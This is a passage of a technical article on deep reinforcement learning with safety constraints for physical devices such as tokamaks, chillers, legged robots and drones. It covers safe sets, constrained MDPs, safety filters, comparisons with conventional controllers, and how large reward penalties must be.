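# Deep reinforcement learning with safety constraints for controlling physical devices

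## What does it mean to control a machine with a trained policy and a constraint?

Deep reinforcement learning produces a controller for a machine by trial and error. A training algorithm lets a neural network operate the machine, or more often a simulation of it, scores the results, and adjusts the network to raise the score. The trained network takes in measurements and outputs commands. Researchers have used the method to make robots walk, to run the cooling plant of large buildings, and to hold the plasma (the hot ionised gas) of a fusion experiment in shape. These machines can break, and some of them can hurt people, even when the controller scores well on speed or energy use. Engineers therefore add safety constraints, which are limits on what the device may do, and do not rely on the score alone to enforce them.

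### The control loop

Any controller of this kind works in a loop. Sensors measure the device, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and an actuator, such as a motor, valve or power supply, carries out the command. The device responds, and the sensors measure again. The measurements make up the state, the command is the action, and the time between one action and the next is the control period. The policy is the function that maps states to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is usually a neural network.

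Control periods differ enormously between devices. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a small network for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego that confines plasma with magnetic fields. The network takes in 132 numbers from magnetic sensors and coil currents and outputs 18 coil commands every 250 microseconds. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran the chillers of two commercial sites with a control period of five minutes. Their state was 50 sensor readings, and their action was 12 settings, including target temperatures and on-off switches.

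A trained policy often runs on top of a conventional controller. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, by Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), the policy for a two-legged robot called Bolt sets target joint angles 50 times a second. A much simpler controller, running 10,000 times a second, drives the joints towards those angles.

### Reward and training

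The usual mathematical model of such a loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a numerical reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real machines meet this condition only roughly. For instance, the temperature and pressure inside a plasma affect how it responds to the coils, but sensors rarely provide them in real time, so Subbotin and colleagues modeled the controller as receiving only part of the state.

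Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward fifty steps away counts about 0.6 times as much as an immediate one. Fifty steps take one second on Bolt but more than four hours at a five-minute control period, so the same γ covers very different lengths of time on the two devices. Luo and colleagues replaced the discount with a fixed look-ahead, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand.

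The designer uses the reward to specify what the machine should achieve. At DIII-D, the reward was 1 when the plasma had the target shape and fell towards 0 as the shape moved away from the target. For the chillers, it was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute period.

A new network has random weights, so its first actions are close to random. The algorithm runs it through many episodes and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In the algorithm that Subbotin and colleagues used, a second network estimates the return that will follow each action, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favor actions with higher estimates. Training one controller took less than 24 hours on a cluster with 512 processor threads. All the trial and error happened in a simulator, where losing the plasma does no damage, and the finished network ran on the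 tokamak without further tuning.

### Failure and the safe set

Engineers mostly care about limits on physical quantities, such as the maximum temperatures and pressures in a data centre. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists altitude corridors for drones and maximum joint torques for robot arms, where exceeding the maximum even once can permanently damage the hardware. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) gives limits on current and landing speed. Too much current trips a protective shutdown, while landing too fast can fracture the machine.

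Luo and colleagues separate limits on the action from limits on the sensor readings. Limits on the action are much easier to respect, because a line of code can reduce any command above the maximum to the maximum. A reading such as a water temperature changes some time after the command, through the physics of the plant, so respecting its limit requires a prediction. Which kind of limit applies to a quantity can depend on what the policy commands. Bolt's policy commands angles, and the torque results from them, so a torque limit is not a limit on the action, as it would be if the policy commanded torques.

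For limits that need foresight, the basic notion is the failure set: the states that the device must never enter. A cart on a straight track makes the difficulty visible. The cart is heading for a wall. Its state is two numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it, and its action is an acceleration, with maximum braking of 2 m/s². The failure set is d < 0, meaning that the cart has run into the wall. (A cart that comes to rest just touching it has stopped in time.)

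A cart moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in time v/a. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 4 m/s, with full braking of 2 m/s², that distance is 4 m. If the cart is moving at that speed 3 m from the wall, it can no longer avoid a collision. Even with full braking from that moment, it hits the wall one second later at 2 m/s. A sensor that reports only contact would show no failure until the impact.

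Avoiding the failure set one step at a time is therefore not enough. Suppose the control period is 0.1 s and a rule forbids only actions that would put the cart into the wall by the next step. The cart starts 5 m away at 4 m/s, where it could still stop comfortably. The rule lets it coast for twelve steps, until it is 0.2 m from the wall and every action, including full braking, ends in a collision. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) states the general problem: a requirement to stay out of the failure set at each step can become impossible to meet, because some states that have not yet failed lead to failure whatever the controller does. The same problem arises with moving obstacles. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay 30 m apart. One of them can be just outside that distance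 and closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

What the controller has to protect is a smaller region, the safe set: the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel. For a cart moving towards the wall it is

d ≥ v²/(2a)

and for a cart that is standing still or moving away it is simply d ≥ 0. To see that this is exactly the right boundary, take the margin m = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after a full stop. Under full braking the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so m stays constant. Gentler braking makes m fall, and coasting makes it fall faster. A cart with m at zero or above can therefore always keep it there by braking fully. Once m is negative, no action can raise it before the cart reaches the wall. At 3 m and 4 m/s, m is −1 m. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same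 boundary for a general object with limited acceleration, and give a car approaching a wall as one instance.

The boundary depends on the brakes as much as on the wall. If a wet track halves the cart's maximum deceleration to 1 m/s², a cart moving at 4 m/s needs 8 m to stop, even though the wall and the failure set have not changed. Speed matters even more, because doubling it quadruples the stopping distance.

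Once the safe set is known, checking one step at a time works, provided the check tests whether the next state is in that set. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the permitted state-action pairs this way. The cart that starts at 5 m may now coast for two steps, to 4.2 m. A third step would take it to 3.8 m, where it could no longer stop in time, so the check rejects coasting at 4.2 m, where full braking can still stop the cart in time.

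The cart's safe set has a formula because its state is two numbers and its physics is simple. For machines with many joints or many temperatures there is usually no such formula, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the sets engineers can compute may be far smaller than the true one. The meaning of "safe" also varies between papers. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for every state outside the failure set, even if failure is unavoidable from there, so the cart at 3 m counts as safe. The paper calls a state "viable" if failure can still be avoided.

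### Where a limit can act

A designer who knows the limit can put it in the reward, in the training objective, or in the path from the policy to the actuator.

A designer can put a limit in the reward by subtracting a penalty when the device breaks the limit or comes near it. Training then favours policies that incur smaller penalties. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a controller for an Australian university's chillers. The controller's reward is heavily negative unless the cooling supplied matches the load and the returning water is within its temperature bounds. An action can earn a positive reward only if it meets these requirements.

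When a constraint is part of the training objective, the algorithm tracks violations as a cost separate from the reward. It looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within a budget. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). For the Bolt robot, Roux and colleagues required that the probability of exceeding each limit, such as those on torque, joint speed and foot contact force, stay below a small preset value. Such a budget constrains an average, so individual violations can still occur, whereas a hard constraint must hold at every step of every run.

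A safety filter enforces a limit between the policy and the actuator. It checks each proposed action, passes it on if it is harmless, and otherwise alters or replaces it, so the machine may carry out a different action from the one the network produced. The buildings in Luo and colleagues' experiment already had something similar. Their building management system ran its own safety checks and could modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

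On the cart, the designer might set a penalty of 100 points for a collision, set a budget that allows collisions in fewer than one run in a thousand, or install a filter that brakes fully whenever the proposed action would take m below zero. The penalty and the budget affect only the network's weights, so after training, only a filter would compare d with v²/(2a) while the machine runs. The filter requires a value for a, which training with a penalty or a budget does not.

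Designers can also apply constraints in more than one of these places. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a legged robot with joint-angle limits meant to keep its legs from striking each other. These limits applied both in the training simulator and on the real robot through a safety filter. Another rule, which allowed only braking torque once a joint moved too fast, applied only in simulation.

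### Where the idea came from

Constrained training and backup controllers developed separately. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the CMDP to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. When a problem has a modest number of states and a known model, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best policy within the budgets. This method does not extend to a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

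Engineers developed the backup controller so that they could try out complicated new controllers on critical systems without having to trust them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic arrangement, called Simplex, in which a monitor decides whether a simple, trusted controller or a high-performance, untrusted one drives the machine. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), which uses Simplex as a baseline for learned policies, cites a 2001 paper by Sha for the design.

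The untrusted controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system that the jets had carried since late 2014 detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain but not of the pilot, and the arrangement is attractive for the same reason when the controller is a neural network.

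Researchers began applying both lines of work to deep networks in about 2017. By then such networks could play Atari games and move simulated robots, but training left them free to try any behaviour. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) extended the CMDP to networks with thousands of parameters, bounded how far each update could overshoot the cost limit, and tested the method on simulated walking robots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) put a "shield" between learner and environment that works out in advance which states lead unavoidably to a violation. Its example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) added a final layer to the policy that makes the smallest change to an action needed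 to keep the readings within their limits. They remarked that production systems often already had an inefficient, conservative policy ready to take over when something looked unsafe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three current filter designs, all of which still depend on having a backup manoeuvre ready.

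## Why train a neural network instead of using a conventional controller?

Engineers had good controllers long before deep learning, so a trained policy needs an advantage that justifies the extra safety work it requires. The usual alternatives are PID control, linear-quadratic regulation and model predictive control, which differ mainly in how much the engineer must know about the device.

### Three conventional controllers

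A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller works from an error e, the difference between a measured quantity and its target. Its command is

u = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second removes a persistent offset, and the third damps the approach to the target. The engineer has to choose the three gains, often by trial on the machine, but needs no model of the device. The error can be hard to measure. At the DIII-D tokamak, for example, no sensor directly measures the plasma outline that the system has to control. Subbotin and colleagues describe how the conventional system fits an approximate solution of the plasma's equilibrium equation to the magnetic readings and computes how far the outline lies from chosen target points. PID controllers then turn these errors into coil commands, and engineers have to retune the gains for different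 plasma shapes.

Linear-quadratic regulation (LQR) replaces the hand tuning with a calculation. The engineer supplies a linear model of the device and a cost that adds up the squared deviations from the target and the squared actions, each with a weight. A standard equation then gives the gains that minimise the total cost. For the cart, with the wall as the target and the cost d² + 2v² + u², where u is the acceleration, the best command is to brake at 2v − d, and to accelerate when this number is negative. If the cart starts from rest 10 m away, this controller brings it gently up to the wall. But the cost does not include the cart's 2 m/s² limit on acceleration and braking. If the cart starts from rest 100 m away, it accelerates as hard as it can until it is 34 m from the wall and moving at 16 m/s, and it hits the wall because it needs 66 m to stop.

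Model predictive control (MPC) includes the limits in the calculation. In every control period, a solver uses a model to predict the effects of different action sequences over the next few seconds (the horizon). It searches for the sequence that best meets the control objective while keeping all predicted states and actions within their limits. The device carries out only the first action, and the calculation starts again from the new measurements. For the cart, the engineer enters the braking limit and d ≥ 0 as constraints. If the horizon is too short, the controller may brake too late. With a one-second horizon, the cart could reach a point 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, because full braking would keep it off the wall for exactly one more second. After that, no plan satisfies the constraint. A two-second horizon prevents this at 4 m/s, as does requiring every plan to end with the cart at rest.

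MPC therefore needs a model, an estimate of the current state, and a solver that finishes within the control period. Solvers reliably find the best plan when the model is linear and the cost is quadratic. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the two methods, reports that solvers may not return any plan that respects the limits when the model is nonlinear.

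### The case for a trained policy

LQR and MPC belong to the field of optimal control. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, presents optimal control and reinforcement learning as two perspectives on the same decision problem, with shared mathematics. A large practical difference is that MPC optimises while the machine runs, whereas reinforcement learning usually does most of its optimising beforehand. The case for a trained policy assumes that the device is hard to model in a form that a solver can use, its state is large or includes images or contact, it needs commands within milliseconds, and engineers can optimise in advance.

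The argument about modelling is strongest for machines that touch things. Many model predictive control (MPC) solvers use the model's derivatives, so they need the model to be smooth, but motion changes abruptly when a foot strikes the ground. A simulator used for training doesn't have to be smooth, so it can include if-then rules and detailed physics. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that MPC for legged robots typically relies on simplified dynamics, which are less accurate when contact matters, while policies trained in simulation have crossed complex terrain.

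But someone still has to build the simulator, and Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, point out that a detailed simulator for every building would bring back the engineering work that reinforcement learning was supposed to remove. Some versions of model predictive control (MPC) also need only a simulator. They try many random action sequences and keep the best, although the number of sequences they need grows steeply with the plan's length and the number of actuators.

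Errors in the simulator can also hurt a policy more than they hurt a conventional controller. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in a simulator that left out the motors' dynamics and limits, then tested it in one that included them. The policy scored 2.9 out of 15, while a policy trained with the motors' dynamics and limits included scored 13.1. A conventional controller tuned in the simpler simulator still scored 12.7.

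A neural network can handle a large state. On DIII-D, the network took in the raw magnetic signals, so it needed neither the reconstructed outline nor the PID controllers for plasma shape. A network can also take camera images as input, which a conventional controller would first have to turn into positions and speeds. Few comparisons test this advantage, because most gave both methods the same state, according to the 2025 survey. MPC can also work with a large state. In one study in the survey, it outperformed reinforcement learning on a flexible robot arm with a rather high-dimensional state.

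How much speed matters depends on the device. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) cites an MPC system for walking on rough terrain that takes about 15 ms to compute each command. That would just fit the 20 ms control period of the Bolt robot's policy, but it is 60 times too slow for the 250 microseconds at DIII-D. MPC's slower speed hardly matters in buildings. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues timed MPC and a trained network on a simulated heat pump. MPC took about 4 seconds per command and the network 22 microseconds, but the heat pump needed a new command only every 15 minutes.

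Training can be quick, but it may have to be repeated when the device changes. The learners in the heat pump study trained in 10 to 13 minutes each on one graphics processor, although the researchers first ran 128 trials for each version to choose the training settings. Fitting the MPC model took 16 seconds. Each DIII-D policy works with only one wiring of the coils to their power supplies, and operators sometimes change the wiring between experiments. If a wet track halves the cart's braking, an engineer using MPC changes one number in the model, whereas a learned policy needs retraining unless the designer varied the brakes during training.

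Engineers can also do much of MPC's computation in advance. For small linear problems, they can compute and store the best action for every state. *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends the idea with a network followed by a small optimisation that enforces torque and acceleration limits. Even with this step, the method took only 0.116 ms per command, and its average cost over 100 test scenarios was within 4.7% of a full solver's. A plain network was slightly faster, but it succeeded in only 73 of the scenarios and exceeded the torque limits by up to 46.3 newton-metres.

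Even where the premises hold, a trained policy is opaque. An engineer can read the speed limit and the braking model in an MPC program, but not in a network's weights. According to the 2025 survey, policies also often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in training, and the theory of stability is much stronger for MPC. However, an MPC program applies its limits to predictions, so they hold on the real device only as far as the model and any forecasts are accurate.

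### Head-to-head comparisons

The quadratic cost that an LQR controller minimises can leave out many of a task's requirements, as a spacecraft docking study shows. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a policy to dock a small refuelling spacecraft with a client, and compared it with an LQR controller following a planned approach. The task had seventeen limits, including an approach corridor with a half-angle of 30 degrees and a closing-speed limit that depended on the remaining distance. Breaking these limits during training could end the episode early.

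The LQR controller captured the target in every episode but broke limits on 33.1% of steps. The policy's aggregate violation rate was a third of the LQR controller's, but it captured the target in only 78.7% of episodes, with a spread of 21.1 percentage points. LQR is a weak baseline here because its quadratic cost could not express the limits it broke. MPC could include a corridor and a speed limit directly as constraints, but the spacecraft would have to solve an optimisation problem on board, whereas the policy is a network with 75,273 parameters and needs no solver.

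*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained drone-racing policy with two stronger conventional controllers, both based on MPC. One tracked a precomputed trajectory that specified where the drone should be at each moment. The other followed a path but determined the timing itself. The researchers designed all three controllers with a simple model of the drone, then tested them on that model, on a more detailed one and on a real drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful runs.

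| Test | Tracking a trajectory | Following a path | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Detailed model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The conventional methods were faster on the simple model when they finished. Engineers can make them more reliable by flying the drone less aggressively. In earlier work, the trajectory tracker succeeded every time on a real drone with reduced thrust, but a lap took 6.12 seconds.

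To find out why the policy did better, Song and colleagues trained another policy to minimise the same tracking cost as MPC. It followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC did. They then trained a policy with the same algorithm but rewarded it for progress towards the next gate. This policy passed every gate on the detailed model, where the tracking policy failed. Reinforcement learning was the weaker optimiser when both methods had the same objective, and its advantage came from being able to use a better objective. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, which leaves little room for correcting errors, and a controller that must return to that trajectory may attempt impossible manoeuvres. The progress reward allows the policy to take a different route through the gates, but its mathematical form does not suit conventional solvers.

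Some reported advantages of neural networks over conventional controllers disappear in a fair comparison. Kunapuli and colleagues found that earlier quadrotor studies often trained the policy on the objective used for scoring but compared it with a conventional controller whose gains were tuned by hand, sometimes for hovering. Many also didn't give the conventional controller the information about the upcoming path that it was designed to use. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both methods the same objective, practice flights and information, and tuned the conventional controller's eight gains automatically.

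In simulation, the policy scored 14.2 out of 15 on an ordinary quadrotor, against 13.4 for the conventional controller. On a quadrotor with an attached arm, the conventional controller scored slightly higher, 13.8 against 13.6. It settled on the target path with almost no error, while the policy kept a small offset. The policy was better at sudden movements. When a quadrotor had 0.79 seconds to reach a thrown ball, the policy caught it 65% of the time and the conventional controller 30%. With 1.99 seconds, the figures were 99% and 97%.

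The results are less favourable to trained policies in buildings, where conditions change slowly. Liebeskind and colleagues simulated a house in Brussels with a 15-kilowatt heat pump and measured discomfort in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for an hour). With the largest weight on discomfort in their main comparison, MPC and two trained policies used almost the same energy, between 2.11 and 2.16 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Discomfort was 6.5 kelvin-hours with MPC and about 13 and 14 with the policies. A simple PI controller (PID without the derivative term) used 2.50 kilowatt-hours per square metre and left 59 kelvin-hours of discomfort. However, MPC had the advantage of exact forecasts of the heat given off inside the house, which the policies did not receive.

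The gap was wider when the researchers treated the comfort range as a constraint. MPC then used 8% less energy than the PI controller, and the trained policies used 11 to 13% more. Neither method could always meet the constraint, because an episode could start outside the comfort range and the house had no cooling.

Mulayim and colleagues tested model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning in an occupied house in Indiana, for one month each. Compared with a constant temperature setting, MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy and reinforcement learning saved 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4 to 30.9% and 2.6 to 38.3%, overlap so much that the experiment does not show which saves more. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler, which may account for some of its saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The researchers estimated that reinforcement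 learning would take less labour to set up in another house, with two days of control work instead of five, plus about four days of installation for either method. This version of reinforcement learning learned a physics-based model of the house and planned with it, so it was more similar to MPC than its name suggests.

When a good model was available, most studies in the 2025 survey found that MPC performed better than reinforcement learning, with cost differences from under 4% to 16%. Some studies with poor models favoured reinforcement learning, but they did not test the versions of MPC that allow for model error. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes nonlinear MPC as the more established method in chemical plants. Nonlinear MPC handles hard limits directly but needs a detailed model, while reinforcement learning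 still has difficulty with limits and needs a lot of data.

### When the extra safety work is worthwhile

The sensible first step is to tune a conventional controller on the real objective and see where it falls short. A conventional controller is enough for the cart, because a short program can compute the stopping distance and MPC can enforce it. A trained policy becomes attractive when turning the task into a trajectory or a smooth objective function loses too much performance, as in drone racing, or when no solver can finish within the control period. Training also requires a simulator that reproduces the effects that matter on the real device. The device must either stay the same for long enough or vary in ways that training can cover.

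The safety work requires some modelling, such as the braking deceleration for the cart's filter, which offsets part of the engineering effort saved by training a policy. Some filters are themselves MPC programs. But a filter can often use a rougher model than a controller that has to perform well. The cart's filter only needs a deceleration that the brakes can always achieve to keep the cart off the wall, whereas MPC would also need the wheel friction and the motor's efficiency at each speed to minimise energy use. A trained policy saves the most engineering when a simple model is enough to keep the device safe but efficient control would require a detailed one.

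## Can safety be written into the reward?

Unlike a safety filter, a penalty in the reward needs no separate model of the device, and it works with the usual training algorithm unchanged. In theory, a large enough penalty can keep the device out of its failure set and make filters and budgets unnecessary, but only under conditions that real devices and neural networks do not fully meet. In several experiments, enforcing the constraints eliminated violations that penalties did not prevent.

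### Two meanings of reward shaping

Engineers use "reward shaping" to mean adding any term to the reward to steer learning. This includes penalties, which change the best policy, and potential-based shaping, which does not.

In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state, usually a higher number for states closer to the goal. Whenever the device moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

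F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return at the first step and, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second, so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step, and over a long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to other kinds of extra reward. For example, a cart that gains a point for each metre it moves towards a charging station, and loses nothing for moving away, can collect points forever by shuttling back and forth. With a potential, it would lose the points gained on the approach when it moved away.

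*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the problem, any extra reward not based on a potential might change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the original reward. A potential does change the starting point of learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with a potential-based reward makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts with the potential added to its estimates of future return.

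The cancellation that makes this technique harmless also prevents it from imposing a limit. Suppose the designer of the cart that must stop before a wall sets Φ to −50 outside the safe set and to 0 everywhere else, including the state that ends the episode. The cart loses about 50 points when it leaves the safe set, recovers a little with each step toward the wall, and recovers the rest when it collides, so the discounted total is exactly zero. To discourage the collision, the designer needs a penalty that the cart never recovers.

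### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a risky route earns 10 points more than a safe one but ends in a crash 1% of the time. With a penalty of p points for a crash, the risky route costs 0.01p on average. It remains the better choice as long as 0.01p is less than 10, which means for every penalty below 1,000. In general, if the extra gain is G and the extra probability of a crash is q, the penalty has to exceed

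G/q

With the 100-point collision penalty suggested earlier for the cart, a policy that maximises reward would take this route whenever the chance of a crash was below 10%.

The threshold depends on the rest of the reward. If the designer triples the points for fast delivery, the gain rises to 30 and the threshold to 3,000, so a penalty of 2,000 is no longer enough. Rarer crashes also need larger penalties. At one crash in 10,000, a gain of 10 outweighs any penalty below 100,000. Discounting also raises the threshold. If the gain comes at once and the crash 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the penalty to about 37% of its value, and the threshold rises from 1,000 to about 2,700.

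A penalty in the reward lets the controller trade safety against performance, which can be what the designer wants. If the only harm is wear on a brake pad, a penalty equal to the price of the pad gives the right balance between speed and wear. But if a limit must always hold, the penalty has to outweigh whatever the controller could gain by risking a violation, and the designer rarely knows those gains or the probability of a violation in advance.

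### A penalty that is always large enough

*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, provides the best theoretical support for penalties. It proves that a finite penalty can make the optimal controller both safe and as good as any safe controller, and that every larger penalty has the same effect.

The proof compares the returns available inside and outside the safe set. From any state inside, some controller avoids failure forever and never incurs the penalty, so the best return from there has a lower bound that does not depend on p. From any state outside, failure is certain. If it must come within T steps, the penalty reduces the return by at least γᵀp, so raising p lowers the best return outside the safe set without limit. At some finite p, leaving the safe set becomes worse than staying in it, whatever the device does afterwards. For that p and any larger one, the optimal controller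 stays inside, never incurs the penalty and earns the most reward that a safe controller can.

The paper also gives a formula for a sufficient penalty. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, any penalty above the following value is enough:

p* = [ (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + 1/γ ] / γᵀ

The first term in the brackets is the most reward the device could collect on its way to failure. The second allows for the step on which it leaves the safe set. Dividing by γᵀ makes up for the discount on a penalty that comes T steps later.

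If the cart never exceeds 4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², it can stop within two seconds, or 20 control periods of 0.1 s. Once it has left the safe set, it therefore hits the wall within 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 25, so 100 points would be plenty. For a tank that can go on heating up for 500 control periods after overheating has become unavoidable, the formula gives about 15,300 with the same rewards and discount factor. Because the sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the delay before failure, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. For the cart, that means penalising it for leaving the safe set instead of for hitting the wall, which requires the designer to know where the safe set ends.

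A discount factor closer to 1 weakens this exponential effect. But if staying safe reduces the reward at every step, a higher discount factor can also make failure more attractive, because the controller gives more weight to those future losses.

The necessary penalty also depends on the other terms of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite with a thruster. The satellite fails if it comes within 1 unit of the planet or drifts 15 units away, beyond radio range, and its task is to come to rest at a distance of 10. If the only reward is for resting at the target, any penalty above zero is enough. But a learner may take very long to find such a rare reward, so designers usually add guidance. When the reward was 1 for being within 1 unit of the target at any speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because the satellite could earn points while moving too fast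 to avoid failure. When the reward instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the necessary penalty rose to 136, because staying safe lost many points.

The theorem avoids the problem of small probabilities by assuming the device behaves deterministically. A cart that leaves the safe set is then certain to crash, so q is 1 and the penalty only has to outweigh the gain, adjusted for discounting. Massiani and colleagues expect a similar result for noisy devices if there are states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. Otherwise, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task.

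The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, a start inside the safe set, a limit on how long failure can be delayed, and an exactly optimal controller. Deep reinforcement learning does not meet the last condition. Training that lowers a network's estimate for a state just outside the safe set also changes its estimates for states just inside, because they share the same weights. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for a neural network. They also warn that a very large penalty can cause numerical problems and discourage exploration, so the smallest sufficient one is preferable.

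### Letting the learner set the penalty

*ROSARL* ("reward-only safe reinforcement learning"; Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows random dynamics and has the learner estimate the penalty during training. It defines a policy as safe if no other policy has a lower probability of failure, though that probability can still be well above zero. The method applies to tasks without discounting in which every failure ends the episode.

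Their formula for the penalty resembles G/q:

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. D is the largest average number of steps a policy can take to end the episode. The product (R_max − R_min) × D therefore limits how much more task reward one policy can earn than another, and it replaces the gain G. The controllability C is the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of ending safely, and it replaces q.

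A chain of four states illustrates the formula. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state in one step, and another leads to the goal in two. Each step costs 1 point. If entering the unsafe state costs no more than any other step, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the episode sooner. The penalty has to exceed 2 points to prevent this. If the actions at the start have the opposite effect 40% of the time, C falls from 1 to 0.2, and because the formula divides by C, the penalty becomes five times as large. At 50%, the choice of action doesn't affect safety, so no penalty can help.

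The result is more accurately called a sufficient penalty, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it as the smallest one that works. When the safe route already yields more reward than the unsafe one, the device may need no penalty.

The learner cannot measure D or C directly, so it tracks the highest and lowest returns that its value network has predicted so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This amounts to assuming that C is 1. If noise causes more accidents, the predicted returns fall and the penalty grows.

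Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid world with a pool of lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

Massiani and colleagues then trained a simulated robot to reach goals among obstacles, with any collision ending the episode. The robot failed much less often with the estimated penalty than with two methods that treat safety as a constraint during training, one of them Constrained Policy Optimization, even though both had a cost limit of zero. However, it earned less reward, took long detours around hazards, and still collided in some episodes. The result is evidence that a well-chosen penalty can beat some constrained training methods. The researchers also cite a separate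 benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization and met the constraints.

### When no fixed weight works

A different problem arises when the requirement concerns an average. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a monitoring task that has only three states, a base and two sites. From the base, the robot must go to one of the sites. From a site, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

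The right policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every state. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each of the three places. No policy can do better, because the two sites together require two-thirds of the time.

Suppose the designer writes the task as a single reward that gives 1 point for each step at the base, w₁ points for each step at site 1 and w₂ points for each step at site 2. There are five cases.

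| Weights w₁ and w₂ | What earns the most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returning to the base at every opportunity | The base takes half the time, leaving too little for at least one site |
| The larger is exactly 1 | Moving between the base and that site, or staying there | The other site gets no time |
| The larger is above 1 | Staying at that site | The other site gets no time |
| Equal and above 1 | Staying at either site | The base gets no time |
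| Both exactly 1 | Anything | The right policy ties with every other policy |

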